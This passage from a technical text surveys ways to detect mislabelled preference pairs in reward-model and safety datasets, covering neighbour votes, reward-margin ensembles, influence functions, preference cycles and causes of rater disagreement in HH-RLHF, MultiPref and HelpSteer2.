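The left-hand sides are the probabilities that one, two or all three of the labels are 1, which a researcher can estimate by counting. These three equations are enough to solve for the three unknowns. Zhu and colleagues prove that, for any number of classes, the labels of an item and two neighbours determine the flip rates uniquely, as long as they carry enough information about the true classes.

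Mirroring gives every pair with a true label of +1 a mirror image with a true label of −1, so p is exactly one half. It also matches each flip in one direction with a flip in the other, so e₁ and e₂ are equal. The short formula therefore applies to mirrored pairs without any assumption about p or which label flips more often, but it still requires clusterability and independent flips.

The estimate then sets the number of flags. With mirrored pairs and e = 0.2, one label in five should be wrong, so a dataset of 100,000 pairs would yield 20,000 flags. For ordinary classes, the share of wrong labels must be calculated separately for each recorded label. Suppose 90% of comments are truly harmless, raters mark 10% of those as toxic, and they mark 30% of the toxic ones as harmless. Raters then mark 16% of all comments as toxic, made up of 9% that are harmless and 7% that are toxic. SimiFeat would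 flag 56% of the toxic labels but only 3.6% of the harmless ones, because those are the shares that are wrong.

If all the assumptions hold, the votes are very strong evidence. With e = 0.2 and ten neighbours, a label that only two neighbours agree with has a 99.9% chance of being wrong. If five agree with it, the chance is 20%, the same as before counting the votes.

In practice, some neighbours have a different true label, and the formula counts their disagreement as error. Let q be the share of neighbours for which this is so. Then

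$$D = (1-q)\,2e(1-e) + q\,\big(1-2e(1-e)\big)$$

The disagreement rate alone is not enough to estimate how many labels are wrong. A rate of 0.32 could mean that 20% of labels are wrong and every neighbour is a good match, that 10% of labels are wrong and 22% of neighbours are poor matches, or that every label is right and 32% of neighbours are poor matches.

Zhu and colleagues measured how often clusterability held in CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. With features from a network that had learned the correct labels, an image and its two nearest neighbours almost always had the same true class. The share fell to about 88% when the network had memorised a training set with 20% wrong labels, and to about 79% with 40% wrong labels. This is another reason to avoid representations from a reward model trained on the labels under test.

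Plotting the disagreement rate against distance can help reveal poor matches. Random flips should produce the same rate for the nearest neighbour as for the twentieth, as long as both share the pair's true label. If disagreement rises steadily with distance, poor matches probably account for part of it, and the estimate of e is too high.

### Results on images

Zhu and colleagues tested SimiFeat on CIFAR-10 with labels from crowd workers, about 16% of which were wrong. They measured success by the F1 score, which combines precision (the share of flags that are correct) and recall (the share of wrong labels flagged). With features from a network trained on the images without labels, the majority-vote version scored 82.3% and the ranking version 83.3%. The best of four detectors that trained on the noisy labels scored 65.0%.

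The quality of the features mattered more than the choice between voting and ranking. With features from CLIP, a model that OpenAI trained on images and their captions, both versions scored about 87%. The ranking version scored only 60% with features from a network trained to recognise a different set of 100 classes, and 98% with features from a network trained on the correct CIFAR-10 labels.

The method can work even when clusterability doesn't hold perfectly, because a single neighbour from a different class breaks the condition but isn't enough to change the vote. With CLIP's features, an image and all its neighbours had the same true class in only 64% of cases. Photographs are a favourable test, though, because people rarely disagree about whether a picture shows a cat or a truck, and existing image models separate such classes well.

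### Results on safety data

Zhu and colleagues applied the ranking version to 11 text safety datasets. Seven of the datasets use Civil Comments, a collection of about two million online comments labelled for toxicity, insults, threats and similar categories. The other four contain conversations with chatbots. The method flagged 2.2% to 15.1% of the labels in each dataset, with an average of 6.16%. Some of the flags are clearly right. In one conversation, a user asks how to hack Amazon to get free books, the assistant replies that this cannot be done legally, and the recorded label is "unsafe".

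The highest figure, 15.1%, comes from the Anthropic harmlessness pairs that the researchers had split into single conversations. Without that dataset the average is 5.3%. The same dataset also shows why neighbours can't be used to evaluate the results of a neighbour check. After the researchers changed the flagged labels to match their neighbours, HOC's estimate of the share of correct labels rose from about 50% to about 77%, but some rise was expected because the changes themselves made neighbouring labels agree more often.

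Human review is therefore much more informative. Zhu and colleagues drew 1,000 flagged and 1,000 unflagged comments at random from the toxicity data and had in-house annotators judge them again. The annotators found wrong labels on 415 of the flagged comments, a precision of 41.5%, and on 189 of the unflagged ones. Rereading flagged comments would uncover errors about twice as often as rereading unflagged ones, but most flags would be false alarms.

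The paper reports that the method caught 68.7% of the errors, which is 415 out of 604. That figure depends on a sample in which half the comments were flagged. In the full dataset the method flagged only 4.82%. Zhu and colleagues do not report recall for the full dataset, but their counts allow an estimate:

$$\text{errors among flagged comments} = 0.0482 \times 0.415 = 2.0\%$$
$$\text{errors among unflagged comments} = 0.9518 \times 0.189 = 18.0\%$$
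$$\text{recall} = \frac{2.0}{2.0 + 18.0} = 10\%$$

By this calculation, about a fifth of all the labels were wrong, and the method flagged one in ten of the wrong ones. Sampling error could move that recall by about two percentage points either way. Correcting every flagged label would still leave nine tenths of the errors in the dataset.

Performance also depended on the direction of the proposed correction. When the method suggested changing "toxic" to "non-toxic", the annotators agreed in 73 of 97 cases. When it suggested the opposite, they agreed in only 342 of 903, probably because many of the other 561 comments dealt with the same subjects as toxic comments, or used similar words, without being abusive.

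Zhu and colleagues calculate that the method saves about 90% of the human work needed to find toxic comments that raters missed, assuming that such comments make up 3% of the data. The 189 errors among the unflagged comments suggest that the true share could be much higher, in which case a person reading at random would also find them more quickly. If half of the 189 were missed toxic comments, the saving would be about two thirds, which is still worthwhile.

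HOC estimated that 22.7% of labels in one class and 29.7% in the other had flipped in these data, far more than the 4.82% that the method flagged and closer to the annotators' finding. But the estimate does not fit the dataset, in which raters recorded 86% of comments as non-toxic. With those flip rates, that share could not exceed 77.3%, whatever the true mix of toxic and harmless comments. The researchers may have estimated the rates on a rebalanced sample. If not, at least one of HOC's assumptions must fail here.

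Some of the 604 errors could be disagreements rather than mistakes. Several people had rated each comment, and Zhu and colleagues counted it as toxic if at least 30% of them found it toxic. A comment that a third of raters found toxic was therefore labelled toxic, and an annotator who later called it harmless may simply have agreed with the majority. The annotators also judged single comments, so neither the 41.5% nor the 10% should be applied to preference data. The same check can still be used there, including the rereading of unflagged items, which made it possible to estimate recall.

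### Where the vote goes wrong

Some pairs have no close neighbours. If a dataset contains only three prompts in Welsh, a Welsh pair's ten nearest neighbours will mostly be in other languages, and their votes may have little bearing on whether its label is correct. The distance to the tenth neighbour will be unusually large, and the vote will often change when k changes. A low score is weak evidence that such a pair is mislabelled, so the pair needs a human reader or more data. Deleting every low-scoring pair could remove much of the dataset's material on rare subjects.

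*LEMON* (Zhang, Balagopalan and colleagues, 2025) reduces this problem by giving distant neighbours less weight. It detects wrong captions in image collections, such as a picture of a train with a caption about a plane. It finds the images most similar to the train picture and measures how far their captions are from the plane caption. It also finds the captions most similar to the plane caption and measures how far their images are from the train picture. A neighbour's weight shrinks exponentially with its distance, so the effective k adapts to how crowded the region is.

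Suppose five neighbours of a preference pair, at a distance of 0.1, agree with its label and five, at a distance of 0.5, disagree. An unweighted vote is tied. If the weights are exp(−5 × distance), each near neighbour counts for 0.61 and each far one for 0.08, so the weighted agreement is 88%. When every neighbour is far away, all the weights are tiny, but their relative sizes may still produce a lopsided vote, so it is useful to record the total weight along with the result.

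LEMON also gives less weight to neighbours that themselves look mislabelled. This makes sense for captions, because a wrong caption is a poor guide to whether another one is right, but it could do harm with preference data. If three raters in ten consistently prefer shorter answers, their labels will look suspect, so each will get less weight when the others are checked, and a real minority preference will look even more like a set of mistakes.

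Pairs can also be neighbours because they share a topic, even though raters judged them on different grounds. Suppose ten pairs are about training for a marathon. In some, the better reply is the more encouraging one, and in others it is the one that warns about an injury. If a single encouraging reply contains dangerous advice, the label from the rater who rejected it will differ from most of the neighbouring labels. When this happens throughout a region, the neighbours' votes are mixed even though each label has a good reason behind it. Reading a flagged pair next to its nearest neighbours usually reveals the problem quickly, because the reader can see that the choices differ. Another test is to change the representation or the weighting, which should often remove a flag that depends on topic.

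Raters also make more mistakes on some items than on others, which makes the formula's estimate too low. Suppose half the pairs are easy and have a flip rate of 5%, while the other half are hard and have a flip rate of 35%. The average flip rate is 20%. The disagreement rates in the two halves are 0.095 and 0.455, which average 0.275, and the formula turns this into an estimate of 16.5%. In a dataset of 100,000 pairs, that would undercount the wrong labels by about 3,500.

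HOC can be run separately on groups of similar items, and large differences between the groups' estimates suggest this problem. Zhu and colleagues estimated flip rates for 300 local groups of 250 CIFAR-10 images each and used them to correct a classifier's training. When 60% of the labels were wrong and the risk of error varied by image, the local estimates raised the classifier's accuracy from 70.7% to 77.4%. On a similar dataset with 100 classes, they lowered it from 53.0% to 49.8%, probably because each estimate had too few images per class. Preference data has only two possible labels, which makes local estimates easier, but each group still needs enough pairs to give a stable disagreement rate.

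If most raters in a region make the same mistake, the vote marks the correct labels as suspect. Suppose seven of ten raters preferred replies with broken web addresses, while the other three checked the links and rejected those replies. The three careful raters' labels would get low scores, and the mistaken labels would look normal. A developer could discover the problem only by checking some unflagged pairs against an outside standard, in this case by clicking on the links.

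Neighbours labelled by the same rater cause a milder form of the same problem. If one person misunderstood the instructions and labelled a whole cluster of similar prompts, those labels will agree with each other and the estimate of e will be too low. If the dataset records who labelled each pair, this can be fixed by excluding a rater's other pairs from the vote on any pair they labelled.

### Alternatives to a plain vote

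Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference*, build a related check into reward-model training. Their method, SelectiveRM, compares each reply's recorded rating with the reward model's predictions for replies like it. Matching recorded reply i to the prediction for reply j has a cost:

$$C_{ij} = \lVert z_i - z_j \rVert^2 + \ell(r_i, \hat r_j)$$

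Here z is a fixed representation, r is the recorded rating, r̂ is the predicted one, and ℓ measures the gap between them. The algorithm matches only a set share of the data, ideally the share with correct labels, and minimises the combined distance and rating gap across all matches. If a reply has a low rating in a region where the model predicts high ones, any match for it will involve either a distant partner or a large rating gap. Such a reply tends to remain unmatched, and the model then does not learn from it in that round.

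Pan and colleagues planted wrong labels in three datasets of rated replies and measured how well the trained models predicted the original ratings. On one of them, HelpSteer, the mean squared error was 0.083 with ordinary training, 0.078 with a correction based on HOC, and 0.063 with SelectiveRM. Most of the improvement came from leaving data out. A version that used only the ratings and ignored the distances between replies still reached 0.065, and the other two datasets show the same pattern. The experiment supports excluding labels that clash with the rest, but representation distance contributed little. Because the wrong labels were planted, the results don't show what would happen to a sincere minority's ratings.

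*Find, Count and Fix Wrong Labels from a Trained Model* (2026) deals with models that have already memorised their wrong labels. On the noisiest set of human labels for CIFAR-10, a measure based on the model's features detected wrong labels better than the model's loss did, which suggests that memorisation obscures wrong labels less in the features than in the final output. The paper's own method, which combines the features with the error signal that each label sends back through the network, did better still.

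Another approach compares each item with whole classes instead of with its neighbours. In *Adaptive Label Error Detection*, Chaudhry, Rotenberg and colleagues (2026) fit a multidimensional bell curve to the features of each class and flag an item when it fits another class's curve better than the curve of the class it was labelled with. On several sets of medical images, this method found more of the wrong labels than established methods did, without losing precision. Because each curve is fitted to every item in its class, the method depends less on an item having close neighbours.

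With mirrored preference pairs, however, this method would no longer be a local check. The vectors labelled −1 are exact mirror images of those labelled +1, so the two curves have opposite means, μ and −μ, and the same spread, Σ. The logarithm of the ratio between them simplifies to

$$\log \frac{P(d \mid +1)}{P(d \mid -1)} = 2\,\mu^{\top}\Sigma^{-1} d$$

This is a dot product of the difference vector with one fixed direction, which is also how a reward model computes its margin. It would flag a pair for contradicting the dataset's overall preference, even if all the pair's nearest neighbours agreed with it.

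## How neighbour checks compare with other detectors

A developer who has trained a reward model can also use its reward margins to find suspect labels. A negative margin is a reason to doubt a label because it means the pair contradicts the general preference the model has learned. Computing margins does not require a search for neighbours, and a margin can be informative even when a pair has no close neighbours. However, margins can also flag correct labels that reflect an exception to the general preference. Suppose raters usually prefer detailed replies but want birthday messages to be short. A reward model that has not learned this exception gives many of the birthday-message pairs negative margins, while a neighbour check compares those pairs with each other and finds that their labels agree.

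### Margins from ten reward models

One model's margin depends partly on chance, such as the order of the training pairs. Wang and colleagues therefore trained their ten reward models on HH-RLHF in different random orders and averaged the ten margins for each pair. Comparing the spread of the margins with their mean also shows whether the models agree on which reply is better. For the pair about studying for a test, the mean is −5.86 and the standard deviation is 0.75, so the models agree that the rejected reply is better. For the pair about running, the mean is almost zero and the standard deviation is 0.22, so the models disagree about which question is better.

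The mean margin was below zero for about 25% of the training pairs, even though the models had trained on those labels. Wang and colleagues suggest that these labels may be wrong, but an accurate reward model would produce many negative margins even if no rater made a mistake. If 70% of raters prefer reply A to reply B, the model should score A higher, so every label from the other 30% will have a negative margin. If raters split 75 to 25 on average across a dataset, a model that always scored the majority's choice higher would produce negative margins for a quarter of the labels.

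To test the margins, the researchers had GPT-4 label a validation set, sorted the pairs by mean margin and divided them into groups of 500. GPT-4 agreed with the recorded label on 16.4% of the pairs with the lowest margins, 54.4% of those with margins near zero and 95.6% of those with the highest margins. The margins are clearly informative, since a separate model disagreed with most of the labels that the ensemble contradicted most strongly. However, the 25% also includes pairs with margins just below zero, where GPT-4 agreed with the recorded label only about half the time. GPT-4 and the reward models may also favour the same kinds of reply, and GPT-4's label on a contested pair shows only which reply it prefers.

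Wang and colleagues also divided the training data into tenths by mean margin and trained a new reward model on each tenth. Models trained on the two lowest tenths did worse than chance on the validation set, and those trained on the next two scored about 50%. Models trained on the other six tenths did much better, although the one trained on the highest tenth was not the best.

The sorting almost guarantees the worse-than-chance results, so they are not strong evidence that the labels are wrong. Nearly every label in the lowest tenths contradicts the ensemble, so a model trained on those labels learns roughly the reverse of the ensemble's preferences. If the ensemble beats chance on the validation set, its reverse must fall below chance. This would happen whether the raters had made mistakes, chosen arbitrarily or sincerely preferred the reply that most people reject. The same reasoning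 explains why reversing these labels produced better models. The retraining is also not fully independent of the GPT-4 comparison, because GPT-4 had cleaned the validation set.

### Simpler ways to get a margin

A single model may be enough, instead of ten. In *Detecting Label Errors by using Pre-Trained Language Models*, Chong, Hong and Manning (2022) fine-tuned one language model on a classification task and ranked unseen items by their loss. This ranking found more label errors than several more complicated detectors. For preference pairs, the loss −log σ(m) falls as the margin m rises, so ranking pairs from highest to lowest loss is the same as ranking them from lowest to highest margin.

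Their experiments also show that randomly planted errors can make a detector look more accurate than it would be on real ones. When they replaced some labels at random, the affected items had distinctly high losses. When they instead used wrong labels that real annotators had given, the losses overlapped much more with those of correctly labelled items. People tend to make mistakes on items that are hard to judge, and many of these items are likely to be hard for a model too.

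Another option is a reward model that somebody else has trained, though it reflects the standards of raters other than those who labelled the dataset. Djuhera, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) scored five open preference datasets with one such model in *When Data Is the Algorithm*. In four of them, including UltraFeedback and HelpSteer, the model agreed with 70–80% of the recorded preferences. It contradicted about the same share of labels as the ensemble did in HH-RLHF, even though GPT-4, not humans, supplied the ratings in UltraFeedback. A rate of 20–30% may therefore reflect close calls and the limits of reward models as much as human error.

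A margin can also come from representations without any reward model. In *LEGEND*, Feng, Qin and colleagues (2025) collected harmful and harmless answers to dangerous questions, subtracted the representations of the harmful answers from those of the harmless ones, and averaged the differences to get a direction that stands for safety. They projected the difference vector of each preference pair onto this direction. Using these projections as target margins made reward models about two percentage points more accurate on average, on both Anthropic's harmlessness data and the Safe RLHF data. An ensemble of three reward models gave similar gains but took up to twelve times as long. The experiments tested whether the margins improve training, not whether a low margin reveals a wrong label. Still, a strongly negative projection would be a natural way to flag possible label errors in safety data,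 and the direction is computed without the labels being tested.

### Influence functions

An influence function requires a small validation set with labels that the developer trusts. It estimates how the reward model's loss on this set would change if one training pair counted slightly more. If the loss would rise, the training label pulls the model away from the trusted judgments. Retraining the model for every pair would be far too expensive, so the method estimates the change from gradients:

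$$I_i = -\,\nabla L_{\text{val}}^{\top}\, H^{-1}\, \nabla \ell_i$$

The gradient ∇ℓ describes how the training pair's loss changes with each model parameter, and ∇L does the same for the trusted set's loss. The matrix H describes the curvature of the training loss, and its inverse is used to estimate how the parameters would shift if the pair were given more weight. A positive score means the label is harmful.

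This method is more closely related to a neighbour check than the formula suggests. If training adjusts only the final weights w, the gradient of a pair's loss is −σ(−m)d, where d is the chosen reply's representation minus the rejected one's. The score becomes

$$I_i = -\,\sigma(-m_i) \sum_{v} \sigma(-m_v)\; d_v^{\top} H^{-1} d_i$$

where v runs over the trusted pairs. A training pair gets a positive score if its difference vector mostly points the opposite way from theirs. This is a kind of vote in which only trusted pairs take part, and pairs that the model gets wrong count for more.

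For example, suppose the only trusted pair is prompt A from earlier, which has a difference vector of (0, 2). Suppose also that the model scores replies by their second number and that H is the identity matrix, which leaves vectors unchanged. The mislabelled prompt C, at (0, −2), gets a score of 0.42, and the correctly labelled prompt B, at (0, 2), gets −0.06. The harm from C's label is about seven times the benefit from B's, because the model already ranks B's replies correctly.

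In *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions*, Min, Lee and colleagues (2025) applied the full method to a reward model with 42 million adjustable parameters. They compressed each pair's gradient to about 65,000 numbers, which let them score 100,000 pairs in about 11 hours.

They tested it on 15,000 pairs from Anthropic's helpfulness data. To imitate raters who favour long replies, they reversed 6.56% of the labels so that the longer reply won. The trusted set contained 2,629 pairs in which the rater had chosen the shorter reply. In a second experiment, they reversed 4.17% of the labels to favour sycophantic replies, which flatter the user or agree too readily, and used 171 trusted pairs in which the rater had chosen the less sycophantic reply. They measured success by the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a randomly chosen reversed pair gets a more suspicious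 score than a randomly chosen unreversed one. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5.

| Detector | AUC for length | AUC for sycophancy |
|---|---|---|
| Influence function | 0.800 | 0.711 |
| Reward model's confidence in the recorded label | 0.616 | 0.585 |
| Reward model's uncertainty between the replies | 0.589 | 0.533 |
| Mahalanobis distance from the trusted pairs | 0.576 | 0.560 |
| Distance to the k-th nearest trusted pair | 0.582 | 0.533 |

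The confidence score is σ(m), so it ranks pairs exactly as the reward margin does. It probably did poorly because the model had trained on the reversed labels for four epochs and memorised them. A margin from a model that had not trained on those pairs might have done better.

Even with an AUC of 0.8, people would still have many pairs to check. If the influence function caught 80% of the labels reversed for length, it would also flag about 34% of the others. In a dataset of this size, it would flag about 5,500 pairs in total, and only 14% of them would be planted errors.

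The trusted set also gave the influence function an advantage, because it showed which bias to look for. When Min and colleagues replaced it with pairs in which raters had chosen the longer reply, the AUC for length fell to 0.202, far worse than guessing. A trusted set of concise choices from another dataset, HelpSteer2, gave only 0.620. A developer who knew about the bias could do fairly well without any model by flagging every pair with a longer chosen reply. This would catch all the planted errors, since they all favour the longer reply. Going by the paper's counts of how often raters already preferred the longer reply, this rule would have an AUC of roughly 0.64 to 0.70, higher than any of the four alternatives in the table.

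The researchers then ran the method on the original labels. Four annotators, two of whom co-wrote the paper, reread the 100 pairs with the most harmful scores and 100 random pairs, without knowing which reply the original rater had chosen. With the trusted set for length, they judged 47 of the 100 flagged labels wrong and 15 pairs tied, compared with 13 wrong labels and 18 ties in the random sample. With the trusted set for sycophancy, they judged 55 flagged labels wrong, compared with 33 in a random sample from the same data.

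Some of these labels are clearly wrong. In one pair, a user asked whom to call after being locked out of a car. The chosen reply recommended an app for getting a jump-start, and the rejected one suggested roadside assistance. Finding real errors is encouraging, but the 100 flagged pairs are fewer than 1% of the dataset, and precision would probably be lower further down the list.

A simulation in the same paper shows that influence functions also flag differences in priorities. Two artificial labellers, Alice and Bob, judged replies by correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity, but weighted them differently. Bob, unlike Alice, liked long replies. Alice's labels formed the trusted set, so the method treated the highest-scoring half of Bob's labels as wrong, even though he had applied his own standard perfectly. Adjusting his weights to correct these supposed errors raised his agreement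 with Alice by 15.8%. This is useful if Alice is an expert and Bob should learn from her, but if they simply have different tastes, it replaces his preferences with hers.

### Distance is not disagreement

The low scores in the table for the two distance methods may not mean that representations are poor at finding bad labels. Both methods joined the activations for the chosen and rejected replies into one long vector and measured how far it lay from the trusted pairs. One used Mahalanobis distance, which is the distance from the centre of the trusted pairs, adjusted for their spread in each direction. The other used the distance to the fifth or tenth closest trusted pair. The researchers chose the layer with the highest AUC for each method, so a badly chosen layer does not explain the low scores.

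These distances mainly show whether a pair is unusual. A correctly labelled pair about Welsh grammar could be far from every trusted pair, while a mislabelled pair about cooking could be close to many. The label affects the distance only because the vector starts with the chosen reply's activations, so reversing the label swaps the vector's two halves. Topic and wording probably account for most of the distance, and the swap hardly changes them.

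A neighbour check tests whether similar pairs have conflicting labels, which none of the methods in the table does. The experiment is evidence against using distance from trusted examples to find biased labels, but it did not test neighbour disagreement. The influence function's success is mildly encouraging for neighbour checks because, under the simplified formula, it works by comparing the signed difference vectors of similar pairs.

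### The closest thing to a direct test

A direct test would use preference pairs that several people had labelled. Researchers would hide all but one label per pair, then check whether neighbour disagreement or the reward margin better predicted which visible labels the other raters disagreed with. Nobody appears to have published such a test.

The nearest approach comes from Song, Watson and colleagues (2026), in *First-Order In-Context Shapley*. For each pair in HH-RLHF, they found the 15 pairs with the most similar prompts. They then showed a language model one of these neighbours, with its label, as an example and measured how this changed the probability that the model gave to the original pair's recorded label:

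$$\Delta = \log P(\text{label}_i \mid \text{example } j) - \log P(\text{label}_i)$$

If the probability falls from 0.7 to 0.4, Δ is −0.56, and the neighbour counts as evidence against the label. The researchers averaged Δ over the neighbours and flagged pairs with unusually low or high averages. A high average can be suspicious because the label may have seemed very implausible until the examples raised its probability. Another language model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, then read each flagged pair alongside the neighbour that contradicted it most and decided whether either label was reversed. It confirmed errors in flagged pairs 2.2 times as often as in random controls.

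This supports looking for conflicts among similar pairs. But here the embeddings only found the neighbours, and a language model read the text and judged whether they conflicted. That should help when neighbours share a topic but raters judged them on different grounds, which a simple vote handles badly. The confirmation also came from an AI judge, so we can't tell from this result how many people would have rejected the labels.

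The same paper reports a less encouraging result for KNN-Shapley, a label-matching method that gives an item a high value if nearby items in embedding space have the same label. For 1,960 highly rated replies from HelpSteer2, these values had essentially no correlation (0.0003) with how much each reply helped the language model when used as an example. This is only weak evidence against a neighbour check on pairs, because a reply can be a poor example and still have the right label, and because the test used single replies, not difference vectors.

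### Biases that raters share

Neighbour checks depend on raters disagreeing, so they cannot detect a bias that all raters share. Suppose the shorter reply is always better in one region of the representation space, but a fraction b of raters always choose the longer one. Two neighbouring labels then conflict with probability 2b(1 − b), which is zero when all raters choose the longer reply.

| Raters who choose the longer reply | How often neighbouring labels conflict | Average neighbour disagreement for a wrong label |
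|---|---|---|
| 10% | 18% | 90% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 90% | 18% | 10% |
| 100% | 0% | 0% |

The formula from the previous section estimates that only 10% of labels are wrong when 90% of raters have the habit. If all raters have it, the overlap disappears and the region appears to have no wrong labels. A fall in disagreement after new rater training could therefore mean that raters have become more accurate or that they have all learned the same shortcut.

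Reward margins have the same weakness, and training ten models on the same data does not fix it. An influence function can expose the bias if the trusted set is free of it, but someone must already suspect the bias to build such a set.

A language model that did not learn from the raters' labels can sometimes find errors they missed. Song and colleagues used their method on HelpSteer2 replies with the highest possible rating, and the AI judge confirmed 18 of 70 suspected contradictions, compared with 4 of 70 in a random control. The confirmed cases included invented citations and wrong calendar dates. The researchers suggest that raters may favour fluent, well-formatted replies even when the content is false. AI judges can have similar biases, so checking the citation or date directly is safer.

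### Preference cycles

Some inconsistencies can be detected without any representation. If a rater prefers reply A to B, B to C and C to A, no set of scores can reproduce all three choices, because A would have to score higher than itself.

Suppose the true order is A, B, C and each comparison goes wrong independently with probability e. A cycle appears if only the comparison of A with C is wrong, or if that comparison is right and the other two are wrong. The total probability is

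$$e(1-e)^2 + e^2(1-e) = e(1-e)$$

With an error rate of 20%, 16% of such triples would contain a cycle, half the rate at which neighbouring labels would conflict under the same assumptions. Many errors don't create a cycle. For example, reversing only A and B gives the consistent order B, A, C. In practice, raters are also less likely to confuse the best reply with the worst than to confuse two adjacent ones, which makes cycles even rarer.

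*Voting with the Graph* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) measured cycles in the choices of AI judges, each of which compared four replies to the same prompt. Cycles appeared in 5–9% of cases, with 5.0% for GPT-5.2 and 8.2% for DeepSeek-V3.2. A judge that tossed a coin for every comparison would produce a cycle in 62.5% of cases. These figures may not apply to human raters. A judge that always prefers the longer reply would never produce a cycle, so this test also misses consistent biases.

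Many preference datasets cannot contain cycles. HH-RLHF has one comparison between two replies per conversation turn, and a cycle needs at least three replies. OpenAI's contractors ranked replies in order, and even a careless ranking cannot contain a cycle. Cycles are also hard to interpret when the labels come from different people. If three raters rank the replies ABC, BCA and CAB, each rater is consistent, but a majority prefers A to B, B to C and C to A.

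### Why the noise estimates for HH-RLHF differ

Published figures for the share of bad labels in HH-RLHF range from 13% to 39%, largely because the researchers counted different things.

| Figure | Source | What the researchers counted | Data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13%, plus 18% ties | Min and colleagues | Random pairs on which new annotators preferred the rejected reply | Helpfulness |
| 33%, plus 8% ties | Min and colleagues | The same | Later, "online" helpfulness data |
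| 15.1% | Zhu and colleagues | Single conversations whose labels clashed with their neighbours' | Harmlessness |
| 25% | Wang and colleagues | Pairs with a negative mean margin | Training set |
| 39% | Pan and colleagues | Samples that the software Cleanlab flagged | Training set, apparently split into single replies |

Only Min and colleagues had people reread a random sample. Their samples were small, so the true value behind the 13% is plausibly between about 8% and 21%. The 33% comes from replies by models with more RLHF training, where both replies to a prompt may be fairly good, making the choice harder. The two samples differ so much that a single noise rate for the whole dataset means little.

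The 13% and the 25% may be compatible. If raters choose arbitrarily when two replies are tied, about half of those labels will contradict whichever reply the reward model slightly favours. Half of the 18% of pairs that are tied is 9%, and adding the 13% of wrong labels gives 22%. The main difference would then be that negative margins include many near-ties, which seem to be common in HH-RLHF. *Beyond the Safety Bundle* (2024) reports that the dataset's chosen and rejected replies often have the same meaning, and *Towards Data-Centric RLHF* (2024) finds far more pairs of similar replies in it than in other datasets.

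Cleanlab trains a classifier and flags items whose recorded label looks unlikely given the classifier's predictions. Pan and colleagues report that it flagged 125,334 of 321,600 HH-RLHF samples. The total is exactly twice the training set's 160,800 pairs, which suggests that they split each pair and labelled the replies separately. Splitting could explain the high count, because a classifier would struggle to predict the labels of split pairs and would contradict many correct ones. This explanation fits the results on two other datasets, where Cleanlab flagged 48% of the samples in SHP, another set of human preferences, but only 3.6% in HelpSteer, which rates each reply separately.

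Cleanlab's flags can be unreliable on ordinary labels too. Chong and colleagues had crowd workers reread 1,310 film reviews that Cleanlab's underlying method had flagged as having the wrong sentiment label. A majority upheld the original label for 59% of the reviews and agreed on a different one for 14%. The 15.1% for the harmlessness data also counts unchecked flags on split pairs, so neither figure reliably estimates how many raters made mistakes.

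These differences matter when researchers reuse an estimate as ground truth. *RLTHF* (2025) describes experiments that reversed the 25% of HH-RLHF labels with negative margins and treated the resulting labels as correct. Any detector that resembles a reward model would look accurate when tested against those labels.

### Matching the detector to the suspicion

Neighbour checks work best for finding isolated labelling errors in well-covered parts of a dataset, where raters labelled most similar pairs correctly. For rare subjects, a margin from a held-out reward model is a better starting point because it doesn't depend on close neighbours. Pairs that both methods flag are worth reading first, but the agreement isn't independent evidence because both methods use labels from the same raters.

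If a developer suspects a particular bias, such as a preference for long or flattering replies, an influence function with a carefully chosen trusted set is the better tool. In Min and colleagues' experiments, 50 trusted pairs were enough for length bias and about 100 for sycophancy. Somebody has to check the facts to find factual mistakes that most raters would miss, perhaps starting with replies that a language model has flagged. Cycles are most useful for finding careless raters or unstable AI judges while a project is still collecting labels, because the developer can then ask the same rater for all three comparisons.

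None of these methods can settle the pair about running routines. The ten reward models disagree, there is no third reply to form a cycle, and a trusted label would require someone to decide which question is better. A developer would have to ask more people, and ask some of them twice, to find out whether the choice was arbitrary or reflects a real difference in taste.

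## Why people disagree about which reply is better

HH-RLHF records one label per pair, so it cannot show whether a second rater would have picked the other question about running. Two newer datasets, MultiPref and HelpSteer2, show how often raters disagree. Their makers had published only combined results, but Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) released the individual labels in *Diverging Preferences*.

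Four people judged each of the roughly 10,000 pairs of replies in MultiPref, choosing the better reply or a tie and marking any preference as slight or significant. In HelpSteer2, which has about 12,000 pairs, three to five people scored each reply for helpfulness from 1 to 5. Zhang and colleagues subtracted one reply's score from the other's and treated a difference of 1 as a slight preference and anything larger as a significant one.

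By their definition, preferences diverge when raters favour different replies and at least one of them has a significant preference. This happened in 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs. Raters significantly preferred different replies in 11% of MultiPref pairs and 15% of HelpSteer2 pairs. The original public release of HelpSteer2 left out pairs with high disagreement, so anyone who relied on it would have underestimated how often raters disagree.

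Mistakes alone could produce much of this disagreement, as they could with the agreement rates from early RLHF projects. If four raters each independently pick the wrong reply 10% of the time, they will disagree on about 34% of pairs. The case that raters really prefer different replies therefore depends on what they disagreed about.

### Ten causes of disagreement

Zhang and colleagues made a list of causes of disagreement from 100 diverging pairs in each dataset. Three of the researchers then labeled 50 new pairs from each dataset with these causes, and could assign several to a pair.

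| Cause | What raters seem to have disagreed about | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Underspecified prompt | Which reading of the request to answer | 20% | 22% |
| Verbosity | How much detail to give | 38% | 44% |
| Format | Whether and how to use lists and headings | 20% | 32% |
| Aesthetic taste | Which piece of creative writing is better | 14% | 22% |
| Complexity | How much the user already knows | 10% | 10% |
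| Safety | Whether a safety concern justifies a refusal | 16% | 0% |
| Capabilities | Whether to decline a task as impossible | 4% | 4% |
| Comply or refuse | Whether to answer at all | 5% | 4% |
| Refuse or refuse | Which of two refusals is better | 20% | 0% |
| Errors in a reply | Whether there is a mistake, and how much it matters | 14% | 24% |

For example, a user asked a model to pretend to be a PostgreSQL database server. One reply described the server's strengths in the first person, while the other displayed a command prompt and asked what to do next. Both are sensible readings of the request. Another user asked whether a gold or a silver necklace makes a better gift, and got one reply of 356 words and one of 53. A third asked for acceptable ways to physically discipline a pet, and one reply rejected the idea while the other offered suggestions.

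The coders agreed moderately well. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.59 for MultiPref and 0.58 for HelpSteer2 when only identical sets of causes counted as a match. A measure that gives partial credit for overlapping sets was 0.68 for MultiPref and 0.62 for HelpSteer2.

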